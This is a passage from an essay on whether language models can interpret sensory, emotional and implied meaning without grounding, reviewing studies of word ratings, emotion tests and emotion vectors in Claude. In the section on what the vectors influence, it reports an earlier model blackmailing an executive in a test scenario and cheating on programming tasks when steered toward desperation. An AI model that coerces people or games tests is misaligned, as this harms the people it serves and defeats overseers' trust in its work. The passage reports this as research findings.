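The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou is the best-known defender of grounded cognition, the theory that people think partly with the systems they use for perceiving and acting. Eating a lemon leaves traces in the brain's systems for taste, sight and movement. When a person later thinks about lemons, some of those traces are reactivated, a process Barsalou calls simulation. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, discusses Sarah Fisher's point that language models lack many of the specialised systems in which people run simulations.

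Brain studies give the theory some support. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that concepts people rate as strongly visual activate brain regions involved in vision, and that words for movements engage regions involved in movement. This activity could be a side effect of understanding a word, much as reading a recipe can make someone hungry. Brain damage is better evidence because it shows what happens when a system stops working. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that damage to the motor cortex impairs people's processing of action words. But this impairment doesn't show that understanding "kick" requires a working motor cortex.

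*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) cites recent studies which found that people born blind have a good understanding of which colours resemble each other and of what colours objects have. They must have learned most of this from language. Empiricist philosophers such as Locke and Hume did not expect them to acquire coherent knowledge of colour. The findings also test the strongest version of the theory, which holds that nobody can have a concept of red without having seen it.

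Blind people's knowledge of how things look has gaps. In a 2019 study by Kim, Elli and Bedny, cited in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), blind participants had significant difficulty grouping and sorting animals by colour, compared with sighted participants. As Harnad pointed out, blind people also have touch and hearing to build on. Their case shows that language can make up for much of one missing sense, but a model trained only on text lacks all of the senses.

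Language models can recover a good deal about perception from text. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate how similar two colours, tones or tastes are, using written descriptions such as a tone's frequency. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.84 for colour. The best correlations across the three models were 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin.

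The models' pitch ratings also reproduced a peculiarity of human hearing. Western listeners hear two notes an octave apart as especially similar, although one has twice the frequency of the other. The models' similarity ratings peaked at the same distance. To check that the models weren't just looking up frequencies in a table of musical notes, Marjieh and colleagues shifted every tone slightly off its standard pitch, and the correlations stayed high. When they asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it mostly mentioned octaves when the notes were an octave apart. A deaf person who had studied acoustics could give the same ratings and explanations without ever having heard the notes.

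### Ratings of 4,442 words

Tones and colours are a small part of what people know through their bodies. Xu and colleagues tested about 4,442 English words, from "flower" to "justice", on 18 dimensions. The human ratings came from two published collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven of these dimensions, including how positive, concrete and easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience each concept through six senses and through actions of five parts of the body. One of these senses is interoception, the perception of states inside the body such as hunger.

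The models all date from 2023. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. Xu and colleagues gave them nearly the same instructions that the human raters had received. But when the researchers asked how much the model experienced a word through sensing or moving, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience the word that way.

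People disagree about such ratings, so a model can't be expected to match everyone. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's ratings match a person's as closely as another person's do. For pairs of people who had rated the same words, they computed the correlation between the two people's rankings of the words, and they did the same for pairs of a person and a model. A model passed on a dimension if there was no credible evidence that its correlations with people were lower than people's correlations with each other.

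| Model | Non-sensorimotor dimensions passed | Senses passed | Body parts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| All four | 16 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 20 |

The totals fall steeply from left to right, as expected from premise 2. But all six passes on the senses and the body came from GPT-4. For touch, sight, and hand and arm actions, GPT-4's ratings matched one person's ratings more closely, on average, than a second person's ratings did.

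Passing this test is less impressive than it sounds, because the test is lenient. Each person's ratings combine what people have in common with personal quirks. If the two contribute equally to the variation in everyone's ratings, two people's ratings would correlate at 0.5, but a model that gave only the common part would correlate with each person's ratings at about 0.71. A pass may therefore mean only that the model has picked up the average opinion. The failures are more informative, since three of the four models fell short of even this standard on every sense and every body part.

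Xu and colleagues also compared the models' ratings across several dimensions at once. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are included. For each group of dimensions, they treated a word's ratings as coordinates, measured the distance between every two words, and correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the OpenAI models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower on the senses than on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, but about 0.21 lower on the body parts. For the Google models, both gaps were between 0.21 and 0.24.

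The models are thus most consistently weak on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in words, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. Only the second explanation supports premise 2 in principle, because more writing about movement would remove the first problem. The procedure may also have contributed, since human raters saw a picture of the five body parts, whereas the models received a written description. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), a later comparison using the same norms, left out the body-part ratings because most of its models could not process the picture.

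Tests of later models have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a model from late 2024, did about as well as GPT-4. Lee and colleagues tested OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 on 3,611 of the Lancaster words. Their standard was the agreement between two groups of ten people. GPT-4 met it for taste, smell and sight, and GPT-4o met it for taste, smell and interoception. Neither met it for hearing or touch. The standard for taste was low, since the two groups' ratings correlated at only 0.47. GPT-4o also tended to give higher ratings than people did. For example, it rated "teatime" 4.4 out of 5 for taste, while people rated it 2.67.

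In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten open models, most of them from 2025, rate words on 14 scales, including five for the senses. Each model's average correlation with people's ratings fell between 0.48 and 0.67. Kriegmair and Wulff used fairly small models and turned off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

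### What a quick rating can miss

A model that has to answer with a single number may not use everything it has learned. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) looked for visual information in Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text. They gave a model the caption of a Wikipedia picture, either alone or with a cue to see or hear what the caption described, and had it continue the text for 128 tokens. They averaged the model's internal vectors over the continuation and found the ten other captions with the most similar averages. They then found each picture's ten nearest neighbours using vectors from DINOv2, a model trained only on images. Each caption and its picture were scored by the fraction of neighbours they shared, so three out of ten gave a score of 0.3.

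Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" and no cue, the model wrote about where the dish is popular, and the caption's neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, it wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other dishes. Over the whole set, the cue to see made the model more similar to the image model and less similar to a model trained only on sounds, and the cue to hear had the opposite effect. Replacing the sensory words in the continuations with neutral ones reduced the similarity. Adding random visual words to the captions also reduced it, so the details had to fit the scene.

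The word "perceive" in the title goes too far, since the model received no picture and could only describe what such a dish usually looks like. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, the result isn't evidence of referential grounding either, because it compares vectors with other vectors. But the model had evidently learned something from text about how fried rice looks, and it used this more when the task called for it. Wang and colleagues therefore hold that weak ratings like those in Xu's study don't rule out better sensory representations in the same kind of model. The practical benefit was small, as a prompt to imagine seeing the scene raised a Qwen3 model's score from 64.8 to 67.1 when it answered questions about pictures from captions alone.

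Text also conveys much of how people organise concepts. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it supply the word. After 24 worked examples, it gave the exact word 89% of the time. They then used the model's vectors to predict which of three pictured objects people had chosen as the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52% of the choices, compared with 43% for an older type of word vector and 33% for guessing.

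This result is compatible with poor ratings for movement, because a model can learn from text that a hammer and a saw are similar as tools without learning how either feels in the hand.

### Whether pictures help

If models differ from people because they lack senses, giving a model one of those senses should narrow the gap. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images, with their text-only counterparts, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. For each dimension, they measured how strongly human ratings correlated with human ratings for sight. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. The more strongly a dimension correlated with sight, the more the models trained on images improved on the text-only ones. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement for the OpenAI models and 26% for the Google models.

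Yang and colleagues found much less benefit. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the five external senses, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, or whether a person's elbows are above or below their hips when they stand with their hands behind their back. The questions contained no pictures, so text-only models could answer them. Yang and colleagues compared each of four vision-language models with the text-only model it was built from. Visual training raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average. For the largest pair, based on Qwen2-72B, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 63.9%. The best model in the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, and a group of seven graduate students scored 86%.

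The comparison by Yang and colleagues isolates visual training better than a comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, which differ in size and much else besides images. Other results suggest that those differences matter. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colour, although pictures convey neither pitch nor taste. In the study by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.44 on sight, against 0.69 for GPT-4, although its developers had extended it to sound and video. DeepSeek-V3, trained only on text, matched GPT-4 in Xu's test. Images therefore probably explain less of GPT-4's improvement than the figure of 70% suggests.

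The two tests also measure different things. Xu and colleagues asked how much people experience a flower by sight, and captioned photographs could well help a model judge this. Many of the hardest questions in the other study require mentally turning, folding or cutting a shape, for example to work out which way the lower half of a 3 opens. Yang and colleagues point out that developers mostly train vision-language models on captioned still pictures, which contain little information about such changes. Training on pictures could therefore help a model judge how visual a concept is without helping it rotate a numeral. The scores of the four pairs fit this explanation loosely. Visual training added about 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on the others. The larger gain on visual questions is consistent with Xu's finding, but both gains are small.

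The results by sense count against premise 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, above the students' 88%, but only 60% on visual questions, where the students scored 85%. Yang and colleagues had used the same model to suggest candidate questions, which may have favoured it, but GPT-4o also scored 91% on the non-visual questions. These models had learned from images and still did worst on the visual questions, so a lack of sensory input can't be the main reason for their errors. Difficulty with spatial reasoning explains the pattern better.

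### Ratings and experience

A language model can learn to rate words much as people do without sensory experience. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, started with GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings were poor. The distances between words in its ratings correlated with those in people's ratings at only 0.19. After further training on human ratings of 2,358 English words, the correlation on a separate set of words was 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses also improved the model's English ratings, including those for body parts.

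The model received only words and numbers during this training. Since it also improved on words outside the training set, it must have drawn on things it had already learned from text, and learned from the ratings how to express them on a scale. Low scores before such training are therefore weak evidence that the information was missing. Training on questions and answers about the senses improved its ratings much less, which suggests that a score depends heavily on the form of the test.

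*Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (2024) connects the limits of text with a thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows everything about the colour red but has never seen it. It reports, among other evidence, that language models could describe the letter H in detail but had trouble folding it along its horizontal axis. This failure is different in kind from Mary's, because she could fold an H. A model that can't do so lacks spatial skill or information, a gap that a test can detect and further training might fill.

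Ratings would not reveal whatever Mary lacks. Asked how strongly people experience "ruby" through sight, she would give it a 5 and be right. Similarly, if a model knows that lemons are sour, that sourness makes people wince, and that people use 🍋 for disappointing cars, never having tasted a lemon is not in itself a reason to expect it to misread a message containing the emoji. Someone could still hold that the taste is part of understanding 🍋, but no rating could confirm or refute that.

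## Representing an emotion and feeling one

Premise 2 also holds that patterns in training data do not give a model feelings. Language models have processed more text about resentment than any person could read, but few people think a model has ever resented being asked for a favour. Whether this matters for interpreting "Sure 🙂" depends on whether a reader has to feel an emotion, or only represent it, to recognise it in someone else.

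The person who received that reply has just got out of a late shift and feels relieved. They know that a third favour in a month annoys most people, and they conclude that this colleague is annoyed. They therefore offer to cover a weekend instead of sending back a thumbs-up, but they don't feel annoyed themselves. The example separates four things that people tend to confuse: knowing which emotion a situation calls for, representing that emotion in a particular case, being influenced by the representation, and feeling the emotion. It is common to interpret an emotion correctly without sharing it, as this reader does with the smile, and it can be useful, since nurses would do their job worse if they panicked with every frightened patient.

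Interpreting a message therefore doesn't require sharing the emotion at the time. A defender of premise 3 could instead make a weaker claim, that the reader must have felt annoyance, or at least some feeling, at some time. Observing people can't show whether this is necessary, because everyone who has ever interpreted a message meets the requirement, though language models may be the first readers that don't.

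### Tests of knowledge about emotions

Psychologists measure people's knowledge of emotions with multiple-choice questions about short stories. In one item, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The designers based the correct answers on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions depend on how people evaluate events. The correct answer here is relief, because something unpleasant has ended. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave this test and four others to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

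The comparison somewhat favors the models. Many of the people were students or online workers, and the test designers set the correct answers by theory or expert opinion, without asking anyone what they had felt, which gives an advantage to a model that has learned textbook psychology. Several sets of items are also online, so the training data may have included them. Memorization can't fully explain the scores, though, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new stories and answers for all five tests, and people who took both versions found them about equally difficult. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports that the best models outscored the most capable group of people on stories about white lies, double bluffs and misunderstandings.

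Models also rate emotional material much as people do. Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, had GPT-4o and four smaller models rate words and photographs that large groups of people had already rated. For words, GPT-4o's average ratings of happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. For one set of photographs, the correlation was 0.89 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) and 0.81 for arousal (how calm or excited it makes people). Arousal ratings matched people's least well overall. This fits premise 2, since arousal is the aspect of emotion most closely tied to the body, but for GPT-4o the shortfall is modest. Repeated ratings by one model also varied less than ratings by different people, so a model's ratings approximate the average reaction but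 don't reflect how much people differ.

Models score lower on harder tests from 2026. In *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026), a model receives a sentence about two people and chooses one of five emotions for each. GPT-5.5 scored highest of seven models, with 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that weights rare and common emotions equally. That is about 26 points below the level of agreement between people. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, scored within about a point of GPT-5.5, so newer models seem to have gained little on this task.

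Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated apparent emotions from hidden ones in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*. They tested nine models on 480 items, each with a Chinese and an English version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

| Model | Apparent, Chinese | Hidden, Chinese | Apparent, English | Hidden, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
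| GPT-5 | 66.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 | 31.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.3 | 57.2 | 59.7 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.0 | 48.2 | 57.2 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 47.5 | 23.3 |

One of the hidden emotions closely resembles the one in "Sure 🙂". A senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without offering suggestions, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models mistook the junior's restrained resistance for hurt and labelled it grievance. The correct answer was aversion or dissatisfaction.

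A lack of feelings can't explain why GPT-5's score dropped 28 points between apparent and hidden emotions in English but only 9 in Chinese, because GPT-5 has or lacks the same feelings in both languages. Translation, or emotion words that don't match well across the two languages, would explain the difference better. A defender of the argument could still say that someone who had hidden their own irritation in a meeting would have recognised it in this example. However, some of the labels are debatable, since a person in the junior colleague's position could easily feel both aggrieved and dissatisfied.

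*AttuneBench* (2026) used conversations to test eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Ten of them scored between 0.133 and 0.141 out of 1 at predicting emotions. One possible reason cheap and flagship models did equally badly is that the conversations don't contain enough information to determine what someone felt. If so, people might not do much better.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

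A correct answer on a test doesn't reveal how the model reached it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and published the study in April 2026. Their procedure had five steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless".
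2. For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The main character had to feel the emotion, but the story could not contain the word or its direct synonyms.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged its internal state over all tokens from the fiftieth onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
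4. They averaged these states over all 1,200 stories for an emotion and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
5. They removed directions that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues.

The fourth step amounts to

v(afraid) = m(afraid) − m(all)

where m(afraid) is the average state for stories about fear and m(all) is the average over the 171 emotions. The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction about everyday life. The result, v(afraid), is an emotion vector. The further the model's state at some token extends in the direction of v(afraid), the more active that vector is there.

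Sofroniew and colleagues checked which output tokens each emotion vector makes more likely. The "loving" vector promotes "loved", "treasure" and ♥, and it suppresses "supposedly" and "allegedly". So a vector derived from stories is linked to a pictorial symbol as well as to words. This result shows what the model tends to write, but not how it interprets a ♥ that someone else sends, perhaps sarcastically.

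To test whether the vectors responded only to emotional vocabulary, the researchers compared messages that differed only in a number. In one pair, a user writes that they feel great, have taken either 1,000 or a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol, and want help getting more. At the digit that differs, the network's early layers showed no clear difference between the two messages. In later layers, which combine the number with its context, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, and the difference peaked just before the model's reply. Since the messages were otherwise identical and cheerful, the difference must come from what the model has learned about which doses are dangerous.

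The user in this example is happy, but the vector for terror is active, so an active vector doesn't imply that the model attributes the emotion to the writer. In other experiments, the model represented different people's emotions separately. In eight conversations, a suitable reply called for a different emotion from the user's, for instance because the user was complaining about a useless answer. The pattern of active vectors at the end of the user's message was almost unrelated to that just before the reply, with a correlation of 0.11. The model also used one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and a nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's. In this respect it resembles the relieved person who recognises a colleague's annoyance.

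To interpret a resentful 🙂, a reader also has to represent an emotion that the sender is hiding. Sofroniew and colleagues report a direction for "deflected" emotion, which is active when, for example, a character stays calm in a situation that would normally make people angry. They had less success finding a lasting record of what a character feels but does not express. Their classifier identified hidden emotions in 76% of specially written dialogues, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so they did not trust it.

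### What the vectors influence

To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, adding a vector to the model's internal state and observing how the output changed. They first had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. They then repeated the comparisons, adding an emotion vector while the model processed half of the activities.

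Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, these changes would make it choose that activity about 77% and 15% of the time, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the vectors whose natural activation went with liking an activity also raised its score when added.

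The influence extends to more serious choices. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it to zero. The "desperate" vector also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In at least one case, it cheated without any sign of emotion in its text.

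Interpretation requires a more limited kind of influence. A reader who concludes that a colleague is annoyed has to take that into account when replying, but the conclusion doesn't have to change what the reader wants, and a strong emotion can make the reply worse. In another test, a user wrote that their paintings predicted the future and that they were now scared to paint disasters. The unsteered model explained how coincidences arise and suggested a way to check. With the "loving" vector added, the model told the user that they might have "extraordinary intuition" and ended its reply with 💛. This reply was warmer, but it encouraged a frightening delusion.

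Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions, by which they mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person with an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They stress that nothing follows about whether the model has subjective experience. They also describe several differences from human emotions:

- The model has no heartbeat, hormones or facial expressions.
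- The same vectors serve for the user, for Claude and for characters in fiction, whereas a person feels emotions from a single point of view.
- The vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the model may only retrieve the sadness, through attention to earlier tokens, when it becomes relevant again.

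The study covers one model, and its vectors come from stories the model wrote. Research on open models reduces both worries. In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compared emotion directions derived from artificial sentences with those from texts written by people, including English tweets, Hindi short stories and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. In versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of direction ranged from 0.83 to 0.94.

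Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used Reddit comments to map the emotions inside Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. They placed two emotions further apart if a classifier could distinguish them more reliably using the model's internal states. The match between the maps and people's ratings of valence and arousal was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32. But when asked to choose a comment's emotion from 28 labels, Gemma was right only about 19% of the time and Mistral about 14%. Choi and Weber used only correctly labelled comments for the maps, which probably makes the maps look tidier. Even so, a model can evidently represent emotions in an orderly way and still often misidentify the emotion in a comment.

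### Emotions that nobody asks about

A test question about feelings prompts the model to consider them, but "Sure 🙂" in a conversation about a shift does not. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied the effect of this difference in *The Grounding Gap*. They tested 21 models with abstract words, first letting the models list whatever came to mind and then asking directly about emotion and other dimensions.

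For the listing task, each model received 293 abstract nouns and wrote four properties, situations or associations for each, as spontaneously as possible. The instructions gave "sympathy" as an example, with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun". Chlapanis and colleagues sorted all the answers into four categories: things people can sense ("hug"), social relations ("friends"), internal states ("joy") and mere associations ("sun"). They then compared the models' answers with those people had given in a 2018 study.

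| | Internal states and emotions | Verbal associations | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 32.5% | 26.0% | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 44.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.5% | 48.1% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.6% | 47.9% | 0.26 |

The last column shows whether a model mentions each kind of property for the same words as people do. If people often list feelings for one noun and rarely for another, a model with a high correlation does the same. The 0.97 is an estimate of how well two separate groups of people would agree. The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.38, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models agreed with each other much more than with people.

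In a second listing task, the model gave five clues so that a partner could guess the word. On 235 abstract words, the models' best correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. Models did better on concrete words, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53.

The models did better when the question named the dimension. Chlapanis and colleagues had the same models rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion." Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with an average correlation of 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the average model reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. The models can evidently identify which words involve feelings fairly well, but they don't mention those feelings as people do in the listing task.

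Chlapanis and colleagues checked several other explanations. When the models were asked for 8 or 12 properties instead of four, their share of internal states was still about half the human rate or less. Telling the models to draw on moments they had personally experienced lowered the correlations, and telling them to answer as an ordinary person would raised the best one only to 0.34. Qwen3 models with vision did no better than similar models without it. Replacing the language model that did the sorting with human coders hardly changed the results.

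Two features of the listing task may make the gap look larger than it is. First, the human answers came from a study of German words, while the models received English translations. But the guessing task used English throughout and gave nearly the same result. Second, the ceiling compares groups of ten people, and ten runs of one model vary less than ten people do. But combining the answers of all 21 models raised the correlation only to 0.39, so a lack of variety explains little of the gap. The word "grounding" in the title is also broader than the evidence, because the experiment measured which kinds of property a model mentions, not referential or sensorimotor grounding.

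Tests that ask about emotions can overestimate how well a model handles them in ordinary use, where it may have to notice a feeling unprompted. Suppose a manager pastes the exchange about the late shift into a chatbot and asks for an updated rota. A model that would correctly answer "How does the colleague feel?" may produce the rota and say nothing about the smile.

A model that doesn't mention a feeling may still represent it. In the Tylenol test, Claude's vectors responded even though nobody had asked it about emotions. The study by Lv and colleagues also found that recognising emotions and responding to them well are different skills. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on their recognition and reasoning questions in both Chinese and English, but its replies in emotional conversations ranked last of nine in Chinese and eighth in English. One user said she had prepared a candlelit anniversary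 dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. Another model, Doubao, asked about the moment she "forced a smile" through the dinner.

Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, probably contributes to models' tendency to mention internal states less often than people do. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two small models before and after this stage. The share of listed properties that were internal states fell from about 23% to about 17%. The correlation with people also fell, from 0.45 to 0.36 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.41 to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained versions needed examples to follow the task, and those examples can themselves shift the answers. But if post-training did cause these drops, a lack of feelings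 can't explain this part of the gap, since a model presumably doesn't lose feelings by becoming an assistant. Both models already mentioned internal states less often than people do before post-training, so something else must account for the rest.

### A map inherited from people

Sceptics can explain the emotion vectors without supposing that models have emotions. People write about fear and anxiety as similar emotions, and do the same with joy and excitement, so a model trained to predict their writing will learn similar relationships between emotions. Someone can likewise learn from books how the streets of Lisbon connect without having been there. Sofroniew and colleagues were not surprised by the arrangement of their vectors, and they expect much simpler models of word meaning to show a similar one.

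Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, accepts this objection for current language models. Steering a model's representations of emotion concepts doesn't answer it, because the model uses them to predict text, so changing them would change the text whether or not the model had emotions. Zare distinguishes three questions about any emotional state: what it is like to have it, what it causes, and how it relates to other states. Steering provides evidence about what a state causes, and maps of valence and arousal provide evidence about how states relate, but neither is evidence about what it is like to have them.

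This is a strong objection to inferring from these vectors that Claude has feelings, but it doesn't show that Claude can't interpret other people's feelings. Interpreting "Sure 🙂" requires accurate knowledge of how people feel and behave, and people's own writing is a good source of it. Defending premise 3 as a claim about accuracy would require showing that readers without feelings make errors that feelings would prevent. Such errors may exist, because people sometimes work out how someone feels by imagining themselves in the same position, which could help in situations that few people have written about. None of the tests described here isolates those situations, so they don't rule out such errors.

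The claim about understanding survives too, since someone can still insist that nobody understands resentment without having felt something like it.

Zare looks for evidence that a system has emotions of its own in states that follow the system's history and circumstances and that the emotion concepts in its training data can't fully explain. One of Zare's examples is a robot whose battery is running down. Later text can contradict a statement that the battery is low, but it can't keep the robot running once the battery is empty. Sofroniew and colleagues observed that Claude's "desperate" vector became more active during a long programming session, when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. The token limit was a real constraint on the model's work, but the training data could also explain the activity. People have often written about running out of time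 or money before finishing a job, so we would expect the same activity from a map inherited from their writing.

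## Working out what a speaker implies

Premise 3 is that interpreting cues well requires grounding. Hints in written messages are a good test of this premise, because a text-trained model receives the same words as a human reader. Suppose one friend writes "Are you coming tonight?" and the other answers "I have an exam tomorrow." The second friend hasn't said no, but most people would take the answer as a refusal. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature. It belongs to pragmatics, the study of how context and intention determine what an utterance conveys.

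### From an exam to a refusal

The philosopher Paul Grice published the classic account of implicature in 1975. He proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle, by which each contribution should suit the purpose of the conversation at that point. He divided the principle into four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
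- Quality: don't say what you believe to be false or have no evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Speakers often break a maxim openly, and hearers then look for a message that would make what was said cooperative. In a test item from *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (2026), someone asks Betsy how their friend Alex did at a talent show, and she replies, "Alex sang a song." She gives much less information than the question calls for. The most likely explanation is that she found the performance dull and would rather not say so.

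"I have an exam tomorrow" seems to break the maxim of Relation. The hearer can get from there to a refusal as follows:

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| The friend has said only that they have an exam tomorrow, which doesn't answer the question. | Knowledge of the language |
| The friend is probably cooperating, so the reply should bear on whether they are coming. | An assumption about the speaker's aims |
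| People usually study or sleep the night before an exam, and a night out interferes with both. | Knowledge of the world |
| The friend knows this and expects the hearer to know it too. | A model of the speaker's beliefs |
| The friend has said nothing to block the obvious conclusion, so they mean that they aren't coming. | An inference from the other steps |

Hearers rarely notice taking these steps, but Grice held that they must be able to work out an implicature in roughly this way. A speaker can also cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "I have an exam tomorrow, but I'll be there." And if tonight's event is a study group for the exam, the original reply probably means yes.

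None of the steps requires a feeling or a body. Someone who has sat exams may get to the answer faster by remembering the nerves and the early night, but a reader can also learn from text that people stay in before exams. Irony requires more of the hearer. If the friend writes "I have an exam tomorrow, so I'm in a wonderful mood", the hearer has to recognise that the friend means the opposite and represent the friend's actual mood. As with the annoyed colleague, the hearer doesn't have to share the mood to represent it. Grice's account therefore gives little support to premise 3 on sensorimotor grounding and feelings. But it does require a good model of the speaker, which text alone might not provide.

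Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's relevance theory replaces the four maxims with a single trade-off. An utterance is more relevant the more it changes what the hearer thinks, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. Hearers expect enough relevance to justify their effort. On its own, the news about the exam would be of little use to the friend, but a refusal answers the question. Both theories predict that the friend will infer the refusal, but in relevance theory drawing implicatures takes effort, which suggests that a hearer with more time to think should draw more of them.

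A third approach, the Rational Speech Act framework, turns Grice's reasoning into a calculation. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) sets it out in three stages, which in their simplest form are:

L₀(s | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · P(s)

S₁(u | s) ∝ L₀(s | u)

L₁(s | u) ∝ S₁(u | s) · P(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, u is an utterance, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the utterance is literally true in that state and 0 otherwise. L₀ is a listener who takes words literally, S₁ is a speaker who chooses words to inform L₀, and L₁ is a listener who reasons about S₁.

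If "some but not all" and "all" are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "Some students passed" and goes only by its literal meaning gives each a probability of 0.5, because "some" is true in both cases. If only some students passed, a truthful speaker has to say "some". If all of them passed, this literal listener would give the correct situation a probability of 1 after hearing "all" and 0.5 after hearing "some". A speaker who chooses words in proportion to those probabilities says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third. A listener who takes the speaker's choice into account therefore compares a probability of 1 that the speaker would say "some" if only some passed with a probability of 1/3 if all did, and concludes with a probability of 0.75 that not everyone passed. This calculation relies on the meanings of the words, the alternatives the speaker could have used,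 and the assumption that the speaker wants to be informative.

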